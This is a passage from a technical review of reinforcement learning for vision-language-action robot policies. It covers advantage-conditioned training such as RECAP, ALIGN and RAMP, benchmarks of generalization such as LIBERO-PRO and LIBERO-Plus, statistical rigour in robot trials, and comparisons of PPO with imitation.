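A flow-matching model can do this without calculating any of these probabilities. Its learned direction is linearly related to the gradient of the log-probability, so multiplying probabilities amounts to adding directions. At each generation step, the robot follows

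v = v_without + β·(v_positive − v_without),

where the network computes one direction with the label and one without. If a motor command has a direction of 1.0 without the label and 1.2 with it, β = 2 gives 1.4. This technique, classifier-free guidance, comes from image generation, where it makes pictures match their prompts more closely.

Amin and colleagues found that strong guidance can push actions to the edge of what the model has learned, which makes the robot's movements too aggressive. They used β = 1 by default and values between 1.5 and 2.5 where that helped. They relied mostly on the threshold, since a stricter definition of "positive" also concentrates the policy on better actions. In simulated experiments, Frans and colleagues instead fixed the threshold at zero and adjusted the guidance strength after training, which avoids retraining the policy for each setting.

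In theory, guidance should have no effect when the label depends only on an action's exact advantage. Each action's probability of a positive label is then either 0 or 1, and guidance raises that probability to a power, which leaves it unchanged. Frans and colleagues noted this but found that changing the guidance strength could still improve results in practice.

### Keeping the poor attempts

A simpler way to learn from mixed data is to imitate the good actions and discard the rest. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) describes a softer version, AWR, which imitates every recorded action but weights each by exp(A/c), where A is the action's advantage and c is a constant. In the carrot example, a good grasp had an advantage of +0.24 and a miss had −0.57. With c = 0.2, the good grasp gets 57 times the weight of the miss, so the miss contributes almost nothing.

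RECAP labels a recorded miss "negative" and trains on it at full weight. The network can still learn from it what the scene looks like when the gripper is in the wrong place, how the arm moves there, and how negative actions differ from positive ones. Because the labels are different, the network can learn to predict the miss without becoming more likely to miss when the label is "positive".

Weighting examples equally can also make training more effective. Frans and colleagues found that weighted methods produce very uneven gradients, so a few examples dominate each batch. They compared guidance with a diffusion version of AWR on 17 simulated tasks, using the same value function for both. Guidance had the higher average success rate on 14 tasks, tied on one and did worse on two. On a task that required placing a square nut on a peg, guidance succeeded 50.0% of the time and AWR succeeded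 15.6% of the time.

Advantage conditioning also suits flow-matching models because it doesn't need action probabilities. Since training never compares the new policy's probabilities with those of the policy that chose the action, the data can come from operators, old policies and the current policy.

*Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a robot-folding entry that came first online and second offline in the LeHome Challenge, combines weighting with conditioning. Weighting makes good actions more common in the training data, and conditioning then selects among them. The paper recommends the combination for teaching a robot to complete a task cleanly on the first try, as distinct from teaching it to recover from failures.

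### What RECAP achieved on real robots

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a robot with two six-jointed arms. They measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. A robot that takes 100 seconds per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time completes about 29 tasks an hour. At 60 seconds and 90%, it completes 54, so throughput can nearly double while the success rate rises by only 10 percentage points.

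The table compares the final policies with the same model after training on demonstrations but before practice. The last row gives only the final success rate.

| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300 attempts | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% after one round |
| Diverse laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
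| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Box assembly | 600 s | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections in each | Throughput doubled |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | 200 s | Two rounds of 600 attempts | 97% success |

Final success rates were above 90% on every task except diverse laundry. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. The final policy folded and labelled the box about 90% of the time, and most failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

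The T-shirts-and-shorts test is the clearest evidence that the robot can learn from its own practice, because it used no human corrections. The final policies for the espresso, diverse laundry and box tasks also learned from hundreds of episodes in which an expert stepped in, so some of their improvement may come from the additional expert data.

The 97% result shows that RECAP can remove a specific mistake, but the robot only had to fold one orange T-shirt, which always started flat on the table in the same position, where the earlier policy often failed. According to the main text, the robot learned this without interventions, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much human help the policy had.

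The researchers also showed the robot making espresso for 13 hours, assembling boxes for use in a factory, and folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These demonstrations suggest that the policies can run for a long time in realistic settings. But the researchers didn't report success rates for them or compare them with the earlier policy, so they don't show how much RECAP improved performance on new items or in new homes. The quantitative tests all used tasks that the policies had trained on. Even in the diverse laundry task, the button-up shirt was one of the 11 item types in the training data.

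Kong and colleagues did test Evo-RL with unfamiliar objects. This method also alternates between collecting attempts and retraining on the recorded data. They started from π0.5 and collected one round of 20 attempts per task, with an operator correcting mistakes. After training, success at wiping a table with a towel rose from 70% to 90%, and from 55% to 80% with unfamiliar objects. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

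### The comparison with AWR and PPO

Amin and colleagues tested the conditioning step by training policies with AWR and PPO on the T-shirts-and-shorts data. RECAP reached by far the highest throughput. AWR had a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower. Neither AWR nor PPO improved much on the policy from before practice.

PPO's weak result here is compatible with its success in simulation because it had to learn from a fixed collection of recordings, taken from demonstrations and several earlier policies, instead of from fresh attempts. The researchers had to limit the policy to very small changes to keep training stable, so it improved little. They also had to approximate the action probabilities from the flow-matching loss. The experiment shows that RECAP makes better use of old recordings than PPO, which matters on real robots because new attempts are expensive.

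The researchers consider the comparison slightly favorable to AWR and PPO, since both used data collected partly with better RECAP policies. However, AWR and PPO started from π0.6, while RECAP started from a model pretrained with advantage labels, so some of RECAP's lead may come from that pretraining.

### Does the policy pay attention to the label?

Keeping poor data is risky because a network that ignores the label will learn to imitate the mistakes too. The label also has to be correct. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested ways to improve both the label and its effect on the robot's actions.

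The ALIGN paper argues that the usual way of labeling advantages is fragile because it subtracts one value estimate from another and applies a threshold, so a small error in either estimate can flip the label. ALIGN instead trains a classifier on pairs of images from smooth demonstrations. A pair is positive if the second image comes more than 30 frames after the first. To label a new recording, the classifier compares each frame with the one 50 frames earlier. If the robot has dropped a bowl and gone back for it, the later frame doesn't look more than 30 frames further along, so the label is negative.

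The researchers checked the labels against human-annotated recordings. In a bowl-stacking task, the classifier marked 79.2% of the useful frames as positive, compared with 71.1% for RECAP-style labels. About 98% of the positive labels from each method were correct. The improvement was smaller in a key-hanging task.

ALIGN also changes how the label reaches the action expert. A text label affects the expert only after passing through the vision-language model. ALIGN instead adds the label directly to the signal that represents the expert's progress in turning noise into an action. Because this signal adjusts every layer of the expert, the label does too.

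For each task, the policies trained on 100 smooth demonstrations and 100 with deliberate mistakes and retries. The table gives success rates over 30 trials. The χ₀-style method also applies a threshold to an estimate, but it estimates progress within each stage of the task.

| Training | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, smooth demonstrations only | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Imitation, all demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
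| RECAP-style labels, as text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| χ₀-style labels, as text | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| ALIGN's labels, as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN's labels, in every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

In key hanging, a policy trained by plain imitation of all 200 demonstrations succeeded in 1 of 30 trials. With RECAP-style labels on the same demonstrations, it succeeded in 8, and with ALIGN, in 17. This supports the idea that labels let a policy learn from messy data. In bowl stacking, however, RECAP-style labels were no better than plain imitation, so poor labels or a weak connection between labels and actions can cancel the benefit.

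These results don't show that ALIGN is better than the full RECAP method, because all the policies learned from human recordings, without any rounds of practice. ALIGN's labels measure how far the task seems to have progressed, which isn't quite the same as advantage. For example, a careful regrasp might look like lost time even if it prevents a later failure. The classifier also needs separate training for each task.

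A separate experiment suggests that text can have a weak effect on actions in general. A policy trained on three tasks never unscrewed a bottle cap when only text told it which task to do. It succeeded 73.3% of the time when every layer of the action expert also received the task's identity.

Zhou and Levine (2026), who also co-authored RECAP, published a broader critique in October 2026, titled *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*. They studied policies that receive the advantage as a number instead of a yes-or-no label, and found that these policies often ignore it. Replacing the true advantages with random ones hardly changed the direction of the training updates. Asking for a high advantage instead of a low one changed the resulting action less than half as much as drawing different starting noise did.

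One reason a policy may respond weakly to the advantage is that a recording usually contains only one action for each situation. Without better or worse alternatives to compare, the network can predict the recorded action fairly well from the situation alone. Zhou and Levine's method, Advantage Guidance, samples several other actions from an ordinary imitation policy, estimates their advantages and adds them to the training data. It also freezes the imitation policy, which supplies a basic direction for the flow, and trains a second network to learn only how the advantage should change that direction. Both steps made the policy more responsive to the advantage and more successful.

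A numerical label creates another problem. A policy asked for an advantage of 1 aims for exactly 1. If the label is the true advantage plus normal noise with a variance of 1, an action with advantage A gets a score of −(1 − A)²/2. An action with an advantage of 2 then scores no better than one with an advantage of 0. Zhou and Levine solve this by subtracting the score for a low request from the score for a high one. With requests of 1 and −1, this gives

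−(1 − A)²/2 + (−1 − A)²/2 = 2A,

so a higher advantage always scores higher. When the robot generates an action, it applies the same subtraction to the flow directions for the two requests.

RECAP's binary label avoids this problem because every action above the threshold counts as positive. But a slightly better action and a much better one can then get the same label. Across 26 simulated tasks, Advantage Guidance outperformed the other methods that Zhou and Levine tested in their main comparison, including the guidance method of Frans and colleagues, which also uses a binary label. Finer labels don't always help, though. When Wang, Qiu and colleagues gave ALIGN three categories instead of two, success fell from 90.0% to 86.7% in bowl stacking and from 56.7% to 33.3% in key hanging. The experiments with Advantage Guidance didn't include a VLA, so it's unclear how much the method would improve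 a model like π*0.6.

### Adding a prediction of the future

Conditioning a policy on a positive label steers it toward good actions but doesn't specify what those actions should achieve. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a prediction of what the robot's cameras will see. A world model trained on about 4,000 hours of robot recordings predicts the scene 12, 24, 36 and 48 steps ahead, along with the value. The policy receives compressed versions of the predicted scenes and the advantage label. The method, RAMP, otherwise resembles RECAP, with the same kind of reward, an operator's corrections and repeated rounds of practice.

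The RAMP paper describes RECAP as a special case of RAMP in which the policy has to average over every possible future. Suppose a robot could fold either sleeve of a shirt first. A policy given only the label "positive" has to allow for both, while RAMP's policy also receives a prediction, such as one in which the left sleeve is already folded. This can reduce uncertainty about which action to take, but it only helps if the prediction is good. Training therefore hides the predictions 20% of the time to keep the policy from relying on them too heavily. The robot can also run without the world model when speed matters more.

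RAMP achieved nearly perfect success rates in laundry folding, box packing and espresso making. In the last two tasks, it beat RECAP by about 30 percentage points. Both methods used GigaBrain-0.5, a VLA from GigaAI, so RAMP was compared with a re-implementation of RECAP, not with Physical Intelligence's own model.

Better value estimates probably don't explain much of this gap. On about a million test frames, the world model's values had a rank correlation of 0.802 with the correct ones, compared with 0.797 for a vision-language model like the one in RECAP. The predicted scenes seem to matter more. Adding them raised success in box packing by up to about 30% in a separate experiment, where one policy learned four tasks without any data from the robot's own attempts. Some of RAMP's lead over RECAP may therefore come from giving the policy more information rather than from learning more effectively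 from experience.

Other groups have also had to rebuild RECAP to compare it with their own methods. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports that the official code and checkpoints weren't available, so it adapted an open-source reproduction to π0.5. The comparison covers only learning from a fixed dataset and leaves out RECAP's repeated practice. RECAP's data came from the robot's ordinary attempts, in which severe failures were less common, while the RePO-VLA researchers deliberately created slips and displaced objects and recorded the recoveries. The paper concludes that the results don't show either method to be better overall.

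## What do the usual tests of generalization measure?

Most of the success rates so far come from tasks that the policy trained on. Some papers also test "unseen" conditions, but this can mean at least seven things. Suppose a robot has learned to put an orange carrot on a plate. The carrot could be purple (a new appearance) or lie elsewhere on the table (a new position). The robot might have to move an eggplant (a new object) or work in a different kitchen (a new scene). The instruction could call the plate a dish (new wording) or send the carrot to the sink (a new goal). Or the robot might have to peel the carrot, a movement it has never learned (a new skill).

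*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) sorts changes to a task by whether they affect what the robot sees, what the instruction means or how the robot has to move. A single change can affect more than one of these. The distinction matters because a robot can often handle a purple carrot with a movement it already knows, but a carrot in a new place requires a different reach.

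*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extend LIBERO with tests that vary some of these factors. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 48 simulated scenes with new requests that reuse objects and skills from the RoboTwin 2.0 training tasks. The table compares these benchmarks with standard LIBERO and GRAPE's real-robot test. A dash means the benchmark doesn't test the factor separately.

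| What is new | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus | ManipScope | GRAPE's robot test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | – | Objects' color, texture and size | Lighting, camera angle, image noise | – | – |
| Position | Tiny shifts | Objects swap places | Target object or robot arm starts elsewhere | – | – |
| Object | – | – | Unfamiliar objects as distractions | Familiar skill, different object | Unfamiliar objects |
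| Scene | – | Another table and background | Wall and table textures | – | Backgrounds |
| Wording | – | Paraphrases | Longer or less direct instructions | Descriptions by color, size or relation | Rewordings |
| Goal | – | Different target or action | – | Different target or arrangement | "Left" or "right" |
| Skill | – | – | – | Familiar skills in a new order | Towel folding |

### High scores from memory

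Standard LIBERO is a poor test of how well a model handles new conditions. Zhou and colleagues point out that each test task has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as a training task. Only the starting positions differ, and only slightly.

A policy can therefore succeed by repeating a familiar movement. *RHO* (2026) reports that in the LIBERO-Object suite, the object named in the instruction has its own slot on the table during training. A robot that always reaches into that slot will pick up the right object without having to recognize it.

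When Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle of salad dressing that a robot was supposed to pick up, the robot still tried to grasp it where it usually stood. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup.

In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) measured how far the target can move before π0.5 fails. In 200 attempts at each distance on LIBERO-Object, the success rate was 100% at the original position, 91–92% at 7 cm, about 60% at 14 cm and at most 10.5% at 28 cm. At 35 cm, π0.5 never succeeded, even in the half of the attempts where the task was still possible. These results suggest that π0.5 can adjust its reach, but only near familiar positions.

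The model may still contain the information needed for a correct reach. In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read the objects' positions from OpenVLA-OFT's internal state. They conclude that the model represents the moved object accurately but follows a memorized path anyway. Using the network's position estimates to correct failed grasps and placements raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 69.6% to 74.1%, so most failures remained.

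### Results on LIBERO-PRO

The table shows average success rates on LIBERO-PRO's four suites, calculated from the leaderboard figures that Singh and Kanjilal list.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restyled objects | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Reworded instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| New environment | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Swapped positions | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| New task | 0% | 0% | 1% |
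| All five | 52% | 44% | 53% |

A robot that repeats its training movements can pass the first two tests because they change neither the layout nor the goal. The overall average is therefore misleading. OpenVLA averaged 52%, although it never succeeded when objects swapped places or the task changed.

Two models with fairly similar averages can also behave very differently. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) tests a reasoning model that learned only from LIBERO. It succeeded about 57% of the time with swapped positions and with new tasks, 60% with restyled objects, and 73% with reworded instructions. Its average over these four tests was 62%, compared with 53% for π0.5.

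Some of the near-zero scores on new tasks may come from a flaw in the test. The benchmark's loader takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the goal changes. So the robot can receive the old instruction while the simulator checks for the new goal. Singh and Kanjilal cite a re-evaluation, posted in an online discussion, in which π0.5 succeeded 4% of the time with the instruction from the file name and 26% with the correct one. They couldn't determine which instruction each leaderboard entry had used.

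In September 2026, *HarnessPAI* reported higher scores for the LIBERO-tuned π0.5: 39.7% with swapped positions and 30.1% with new tasks, excluding the suite with the longest tasks. On the same three suites, the re-evaluation with correct instructions averages 28% for new tasks, close to the 30.1%. The leaderboard averages only 25% for swapped positions, and the instruction problem can't explain the gap from 39.7%, because the instruction doesn't change in that test. Even the higher scores are far below the 96.9% that π0.5 achieved on the unmodified suites.

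### Results on LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 test tasks with seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates that Fei and colleagues report.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard LIBERO) | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Camera angle | 0.8% | 56.4% | 13.8% | 65.1% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% | 6.0% | 21.6% |
| Wording | 23.0% | 79.5% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
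| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 81.4% | 73.2% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% | 68.9% | 68.8% |
| All seven | 15.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 61.6% |

Part of the difference between models comes from their cameras. OpenVLA uses one external camera, while OpenVLA-OFT also has one on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes much less. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded only 10.4% of the time when the camera angle changed. The layout scores combine two tests. For several models, including π0, adding objects to the table lowered success only slightly, but moving the target lowered it considerably.

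Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *VLA-GSE* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.2% for a model trained only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model and 85.7% for π0.5. π0.5 looks fairly robust by this measure, but it usually fails LIBERO-PRO's position and task tests. A familiar movement often still works in LIBERO-Plus because the goal never changes and many of the changes affect only the camera image.

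A robot in a new home would face several of these changes at once, and changes can do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. If one change leaves 80% of the successes and another leaves 50%, the two together would leave 40% if their effects were independent. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, and it succeeded less often than this calculation predicts.

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. OpenVLA scored 97% with reworded instructions on LIBERO-PRO but 23% on LIBERO-Plus. Harder rewordings may explain part of the gap, but the two studies probably also used different checkpoints or settings, because OpenVLA scored only 76.5% in the LIBERO-Plus study even with the original instructions. Categories within LIBERO-Plus also differ in difficulty and composition, as *RoboSeed* (2026) notes, so comparing a model's scores across them doesn't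 rank its weaknesses precisely.

### How many trials are enough?

If a robot succeeds in 13 of 20 trials, its measured success rate is 65%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%. A second robot that succeeds in 15 of 20 trials scores 10 points higher, but two identical policies that each succeed 70% of the time would differ by at least that much in about 60% of such comparisons.

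An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 65% and 75% takes about 330 trials per policy. For 65% and 85%, about 70 are enough. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 attempts per task for differences below 10 points, but with 100 attempts, a success rate near 50% still has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Many of the real-robot results above come from 10 to 30 trials per condition, which is enough to detect only large gains.

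Researchers can learn more from the same number of trials by starting both policies from identical situations. McNemar's test, which *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) uses, then counts only the cases in which exactly one policy succeeds. *AgenticRoboRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for a planner that gives commands to a VLA. Reinforcement learning raised the planner's success rate from 65.1% to 71.0% on 800 matched attempts. The new planner succeeded in 121 cases where the old one failed, and failed in 74 where the old one succeeded. If the planners were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 experiments. A test that ignored the matching would give weaker evidence, with a difference this large expected about once in 90 experiments.

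Stopping an evaluation as soon as one policy leads makes a false finding more likely. Sequential tests, such as the one in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), account for repeated checks, so researchers can stop early without this problem. These tests can also use partial progress instead of only success or failure.

Running more trials reduces only some of the uncertainty in a test result. A hundred attempts with one unfamiliar mug give a good estimate of the policy's success rate with that mug, but little information about mugs in general. Repeating the training can also produce a policy with a different success rate. In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026), π0's success rate in SimplerEnv had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across three training runs.

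Some papers omit information as basic as the number of trials used to calculate a success rate. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 report it.

### What makes a comparison fair?

A weak starting checkpoint leaves more room for improvement. *HarnessPAI* uses programs written by a coding agent to guide π0.5 through LIBERO-PRO tasks, then fine-tunes π0.5 on the successful attempts. Success rose from 34.9% to 73.7% for the LIBERO-tuned model and from near zero to 53.3% for the base model. The base model gained more but finished about 20 points lower. Evaluations of a new method should therefore compare it with the strongest available imitation policy, including one trained on all the demonstrations.

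Choosing the best checkpoint after testing also inflates results. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 70%, and each gets 20 independent trials. The best score will average about 85%. *HarnessPAI* reports the best checkpoint on its test layouts, so its final figures are probably somewhat too high, although the bias can't account for a 39-point gain. Liu, Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing checkpoints on starting states used for neither training nor the final test.

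Evaluation choices like these can reverse a small result. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small imitation policies on the shortest 75% of a set of demonstrations. At the best checkpoint, success was 86.7%, compared with 76.7% for training on all the demonstrations. When they switched to the final checkpoint, ran more trials and changed the evaluation seed, success was 79.5% with the shortest demonstrations and 80.5% with the full set. Because they made all three changes at once, the experiment can't show how much each one mattered.

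The compared methods also need similar training budgets, counting any human corrections. A policy that has made thousands of practice attempts may beat one trained on 50 demonstrations simply because it has more data. A useful control is an imitation policy trained on the same successful attempts for the same number of updates.

Finally, the training data may contain the same kinds of change as the test. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 attempts generated by the same software as LIBERO-Plus. Success rose from 67.9% to 79.5% overall and from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera angles. Varied training data clearly helped, but the model had already trained on changes in camera angle. VLA-GSE's similar overall score of 81.2% is stronger evidence of generalization because that model trained without these changes.

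Singh and Kanjilal's results support the same point. They trained a model on 132,610 simulated attempts with objects in random positions, without using LIBERO-PRO's layouts. The model averaged 55% success on swapped positions and new tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5 on the leaderboard. But they didn't vary the objects' appearance during training, and the model succeeded only 45% of the time with restyled objects on the suite with the longest tasks.

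A stricter test is to train on one kind of change and evaluate on another. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained their planner on LIBERO-PRO, then tested it on LIBERO-Plus without further training. Its success rate was 72.2%, compared with 19.2% for the original planner. The underlying tasks were the same, so this is evidence about generalization to new conditions rather than to new tasks.

### What does a study need to report?

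A gain in new conditions doesn't always mean that generalization has improved. If training raises success from 70% to 85% in familiar conditions and from 50% to 65% in new ones, the robot has become better at the task, but the gap is still 20 points. A study therefore needs to report both results, before and after training. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) also calls for a record of held-out objects, tasks and sites, and of possible overlap with the training data. At a minimum, readers need to know:

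- which of the seven kinds of novelty the test includes, and how many new objects, scenes or tasks it uses
- whether similar examples appeared in pretraining, demonstrations, practice or the reward model's training data
- how each policy performed in familiar and new conditions, including the starting checkpoint and the strongest imitation policy
- how many demonstrations, practice attempts, human corrections and training updates each method used
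- how the researchers chose the checkpoint, and whether they used the test results to do so
- the number of successes and trials in each condition, the uncertainty, the number of training runs and whether the starting situations matched
- the exact instruction the robot received and the rule for counting a success

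## Does reinforcement learning hold up better than imitation when conditions change?

The most detailed direct comparison comes from Liu and colleagues, who also developed the PPO recipe for OpenVLA. They had a simulated arm in ManiSkill put an object on a yellow plate. During training, each attempt used one of 16 objects and one of 16 table surfaces, with the object and the plate at random positions inside a rectangle. They trained one policy with PPO and another to copy 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that calculates the arm's path. They tried up to 64,000 demonstrations, but success levelled off at about 16,000, both in training conditions and with new objects and tables.

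They then tested both policies in 15 new situations. The vision tests used five new tables, or laid a shifting texture over the objects and the arm ("texture") or over the whole image ("noise"). The semantic tests introduced nine new objects, 16 new receptacles and 16 rewordings of the instruction, and some added a second object or receptacle. The execution tests placed the object and plate outside the usual area, started the arm in a random pose, or moved the object during the attempt. In the table, "kept" is the test success rate divided by the success rate in training conditions.

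| Test | Imitation | PPO | Kept by imitation | Kept by PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Vision: new table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Vision: weak texture | 71.9% | 83.3% | 92% | 89% |
| Vision: strong texture | 55.7% | 63.0% | 71% | 67% |
| Vision: weak noise | 70.8% | 85.4% | 91% | 91% |
| Vision: strong noise | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| Semantics: new object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
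| Semantics: new receptacle | 61.5% | 75.0% | 79% | 80% |
| Semantics: reworded instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
| Semantics: choice of two known objects | 61.5% | 75.0% | 79% | 80% |
| Semantics: choice of two new objects | 29.7% | 57.8% | 38% | 62% |
| Semantics: extra receptacle as a distraction | 67.2% | 81.2% | 86% | 87% |
| Semantics: choice of two new receptacles | 45.8% | 59.9% | 59% | 64% |
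| Execution: new object and plate positions | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
| Execution: new arm pose | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Execution: object moves during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

PPO outperformed imitation in every test, but it already led by 15.7 points in training conditions. In the vision tests, its average lead was 12.4 points and both policies kept 82% of their training-condition success, so PPO was no more robust to visual changes than imitation. Liu and colleagues call the two comparable on vision in this sense. In the execution tests, PPO kept 83% of its success and imitation kept only 51%. The semantic results fall in between, with PPO's advantage coming mostly from new objects and reworded instructions.

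The paper also reports that PPO did 42.6% better on unseen objects and tables at the end of training. This must be a relative gain, since PPO led by 26.1 points with new objects and 12.5 points with new tables in separate tests.

Liu and colleagues suggest that trial and error teaches a way of grasping that depends less on the type of object. Their grasping figures only partly support this. With new objects, the imitation policy grasped the object in 81.8% of attempts and the PPO policy in 87.5%. The gap was 6 points for grasping but 26 points for completing the task, so most of the difference arose after the first grasp. In one recorded example, the imitation policy kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. The grasping gap was larger when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, with the imitation policy grasping the object in 64.6% of attempts and the PPO policy in 91.7%.

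### Why might practice help?

Some of the original gap may come from a weak imitation policy. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped the imitation training early. Their imitation policy succeeded in 62% of attempts across the 15 new situations, compared with about 55% in the original study, while their PPO policy reached 77%. The gap almost disappeared on vision (74% for imitation, 76% for PPO) but barely changed on execution (46% for imitation, 82% for PPO).

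Liu and colleagues attribute the execution gap to coverage. During reinforcement learning, the PPO policy moved through more of the workspace and turned its gripper to a wider range of angles than the demonstrations, which stayed close to the planner's paths. The PPO policy also made mistakes during training, and it learned to try again after a failed grasp and to follow an object that had moved. The imitation policy continued without adjusting in these situations, probably because the demonstrations never showed them.

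The amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference. The 16,000 demonstrations contain roughly 315,000 steps, and PPO overtook the imitation policy on new objects and tables after about 400,000 steps of practice. Quadrupling the demonstrations didn't help, but more demonstrations from the same planner mostly repeat the same paths.

Training an imitation policy on the PPO policy's successful attempts would directly test the coverage explanation. If it did as well as PPO in the execution tests, the data would be enough to explain the gap, but if it still did worse, something else about reinforcement learning would matter, such as learning from failures. Another test would keep the planner but add recoveries to its demonstrations, using different disturbances from those in the evaluation. Liu and colleagues ran neither test, and they list their reliance on planner demonstrations as a limitation.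 Human demonstrations vary more, so imitation might do better with them.

Other work gives the coverage explanation indirect support. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used small policies trained with reinforcement learning to generate demonstrations for a VLA. It compared two datasets of the same size, one in which the policies solved each task in several distinct ways and one in which ordinary reinforcement learning had settled on a single way. After further training on new LIBERO tasks, the VLA that had learned from the varied dataset did better. Varied data therefore helped an imitation learner, although the experiment didn't compare imitation with reinforcement learning directly.

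For language models, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves in a simplified setting that supervised fine-tuning generalizes to new problems if the training data cover the necessary solution methods well enough, while reinforcement learning generalizes even without that condition. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) offers a rival explanation based on vision-language models. It argues that reinforcement learning in effect weights examples by difficulty, whereas supervised fine-tuning weights them equally. Supervised fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning in new conditions when the hard examples were removed before training. Nobody has yet shown that this explains the results for robots.

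### How much of the gain carries over for π0 and π0.5?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, measured success rates in familiar and new conditions, before and after reinforcement learning, on three benchmarks. Their own method, DRIVE, adds a reward for succeeding in different ways. The table lists the rate in familiar conditions first. The LIBERO-Plus figures are averages over its four suites, and the RoboTwin 2.0 figures cover two tasks, ringing a bell and pressing a stapler.

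| Model and benchmark | Before | After ordinary PPO | After DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-Plus | 28.2% / 20.3% | 67.8% / 46.6% | 68.8% / 48.6% |
| π0, ManiSkill3 | 39.7% / 21.1% | 66.2% / 35.5% | 68.4% / 40.3% |
| π0, RoboTwin 2.0 | 42.0% / 46.1% | 65.9% / 62.1% | 70.6% / 71.4% |
| π0, average | 36.6% / 29.2% | 66.6% / 48.1% | 69.3% / 53.4% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 65.8% / 59.8% | 82.9% / 71.2% | 84.0% / 73.3% |
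| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 55.3% / 34.2% | 81.5% / 48.6% | 86.8% / 51.9% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin 2.0 | 78.7% / 79.7% | 93.3% / 93.6% | 93.8% / 94.2% |
| π0.5, average | 66.6% / 57.9% | 85.9% / 71.1% | 88.2% / 73.1% |

Ordinary PPO raised π0's average by 30.0 points in familiar conditions and 18.9 in new ones, so the gain in new conditions was 63% as large. For π0.5, the gains were 19.3 and 13.2 points, a ratio of 68%. On ManiSkill3, which uses the tests from Liu and colleagues, the ratio was only about 55% for both models.

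The policies improved in new conditions, but they improved more in familiar ones, so the gap between the two grew from 7.4 to 18.5 points for π0 and from 8.7 to 14.8 for π0.5. In Liu and colleagues' OpenVLA study, the gap was smaller with PPO (18.7 points) than with imitation (23.6). That study compared PPO with an imitation policy trained on 16,000 demonstrations under the same range of conditions. Li, Liu and colleagues instead compared each policy with itself before reinforcement learning, and didn't test what more imitation would have achieved with the same effort.

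The result also depends on when training stops. During reinforcement learning on ManiSkill3, π0.5's success rate in new conditions fluctuated between checkpoints, while its success rate in familiar conditions rose more steadily.

The LIBERO-Plus results don't measure performance on new tasks, because each suite kept its ten original tasks. The robot practised these tasks with 240 variations in layout and background. The test then used other layouts and backgrounds, along with kinds of changes the robot had not practised with, such as new camera angles, lighting and wording.

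### Keeping more than one way to succeed

A policy that can do a task in two ways can fall back on one if the other stops working. Li, Liu and colleagues found that attempts became more alike overall during reinforcement learning, as in the ExToken study, but that the successful ones became more varied.

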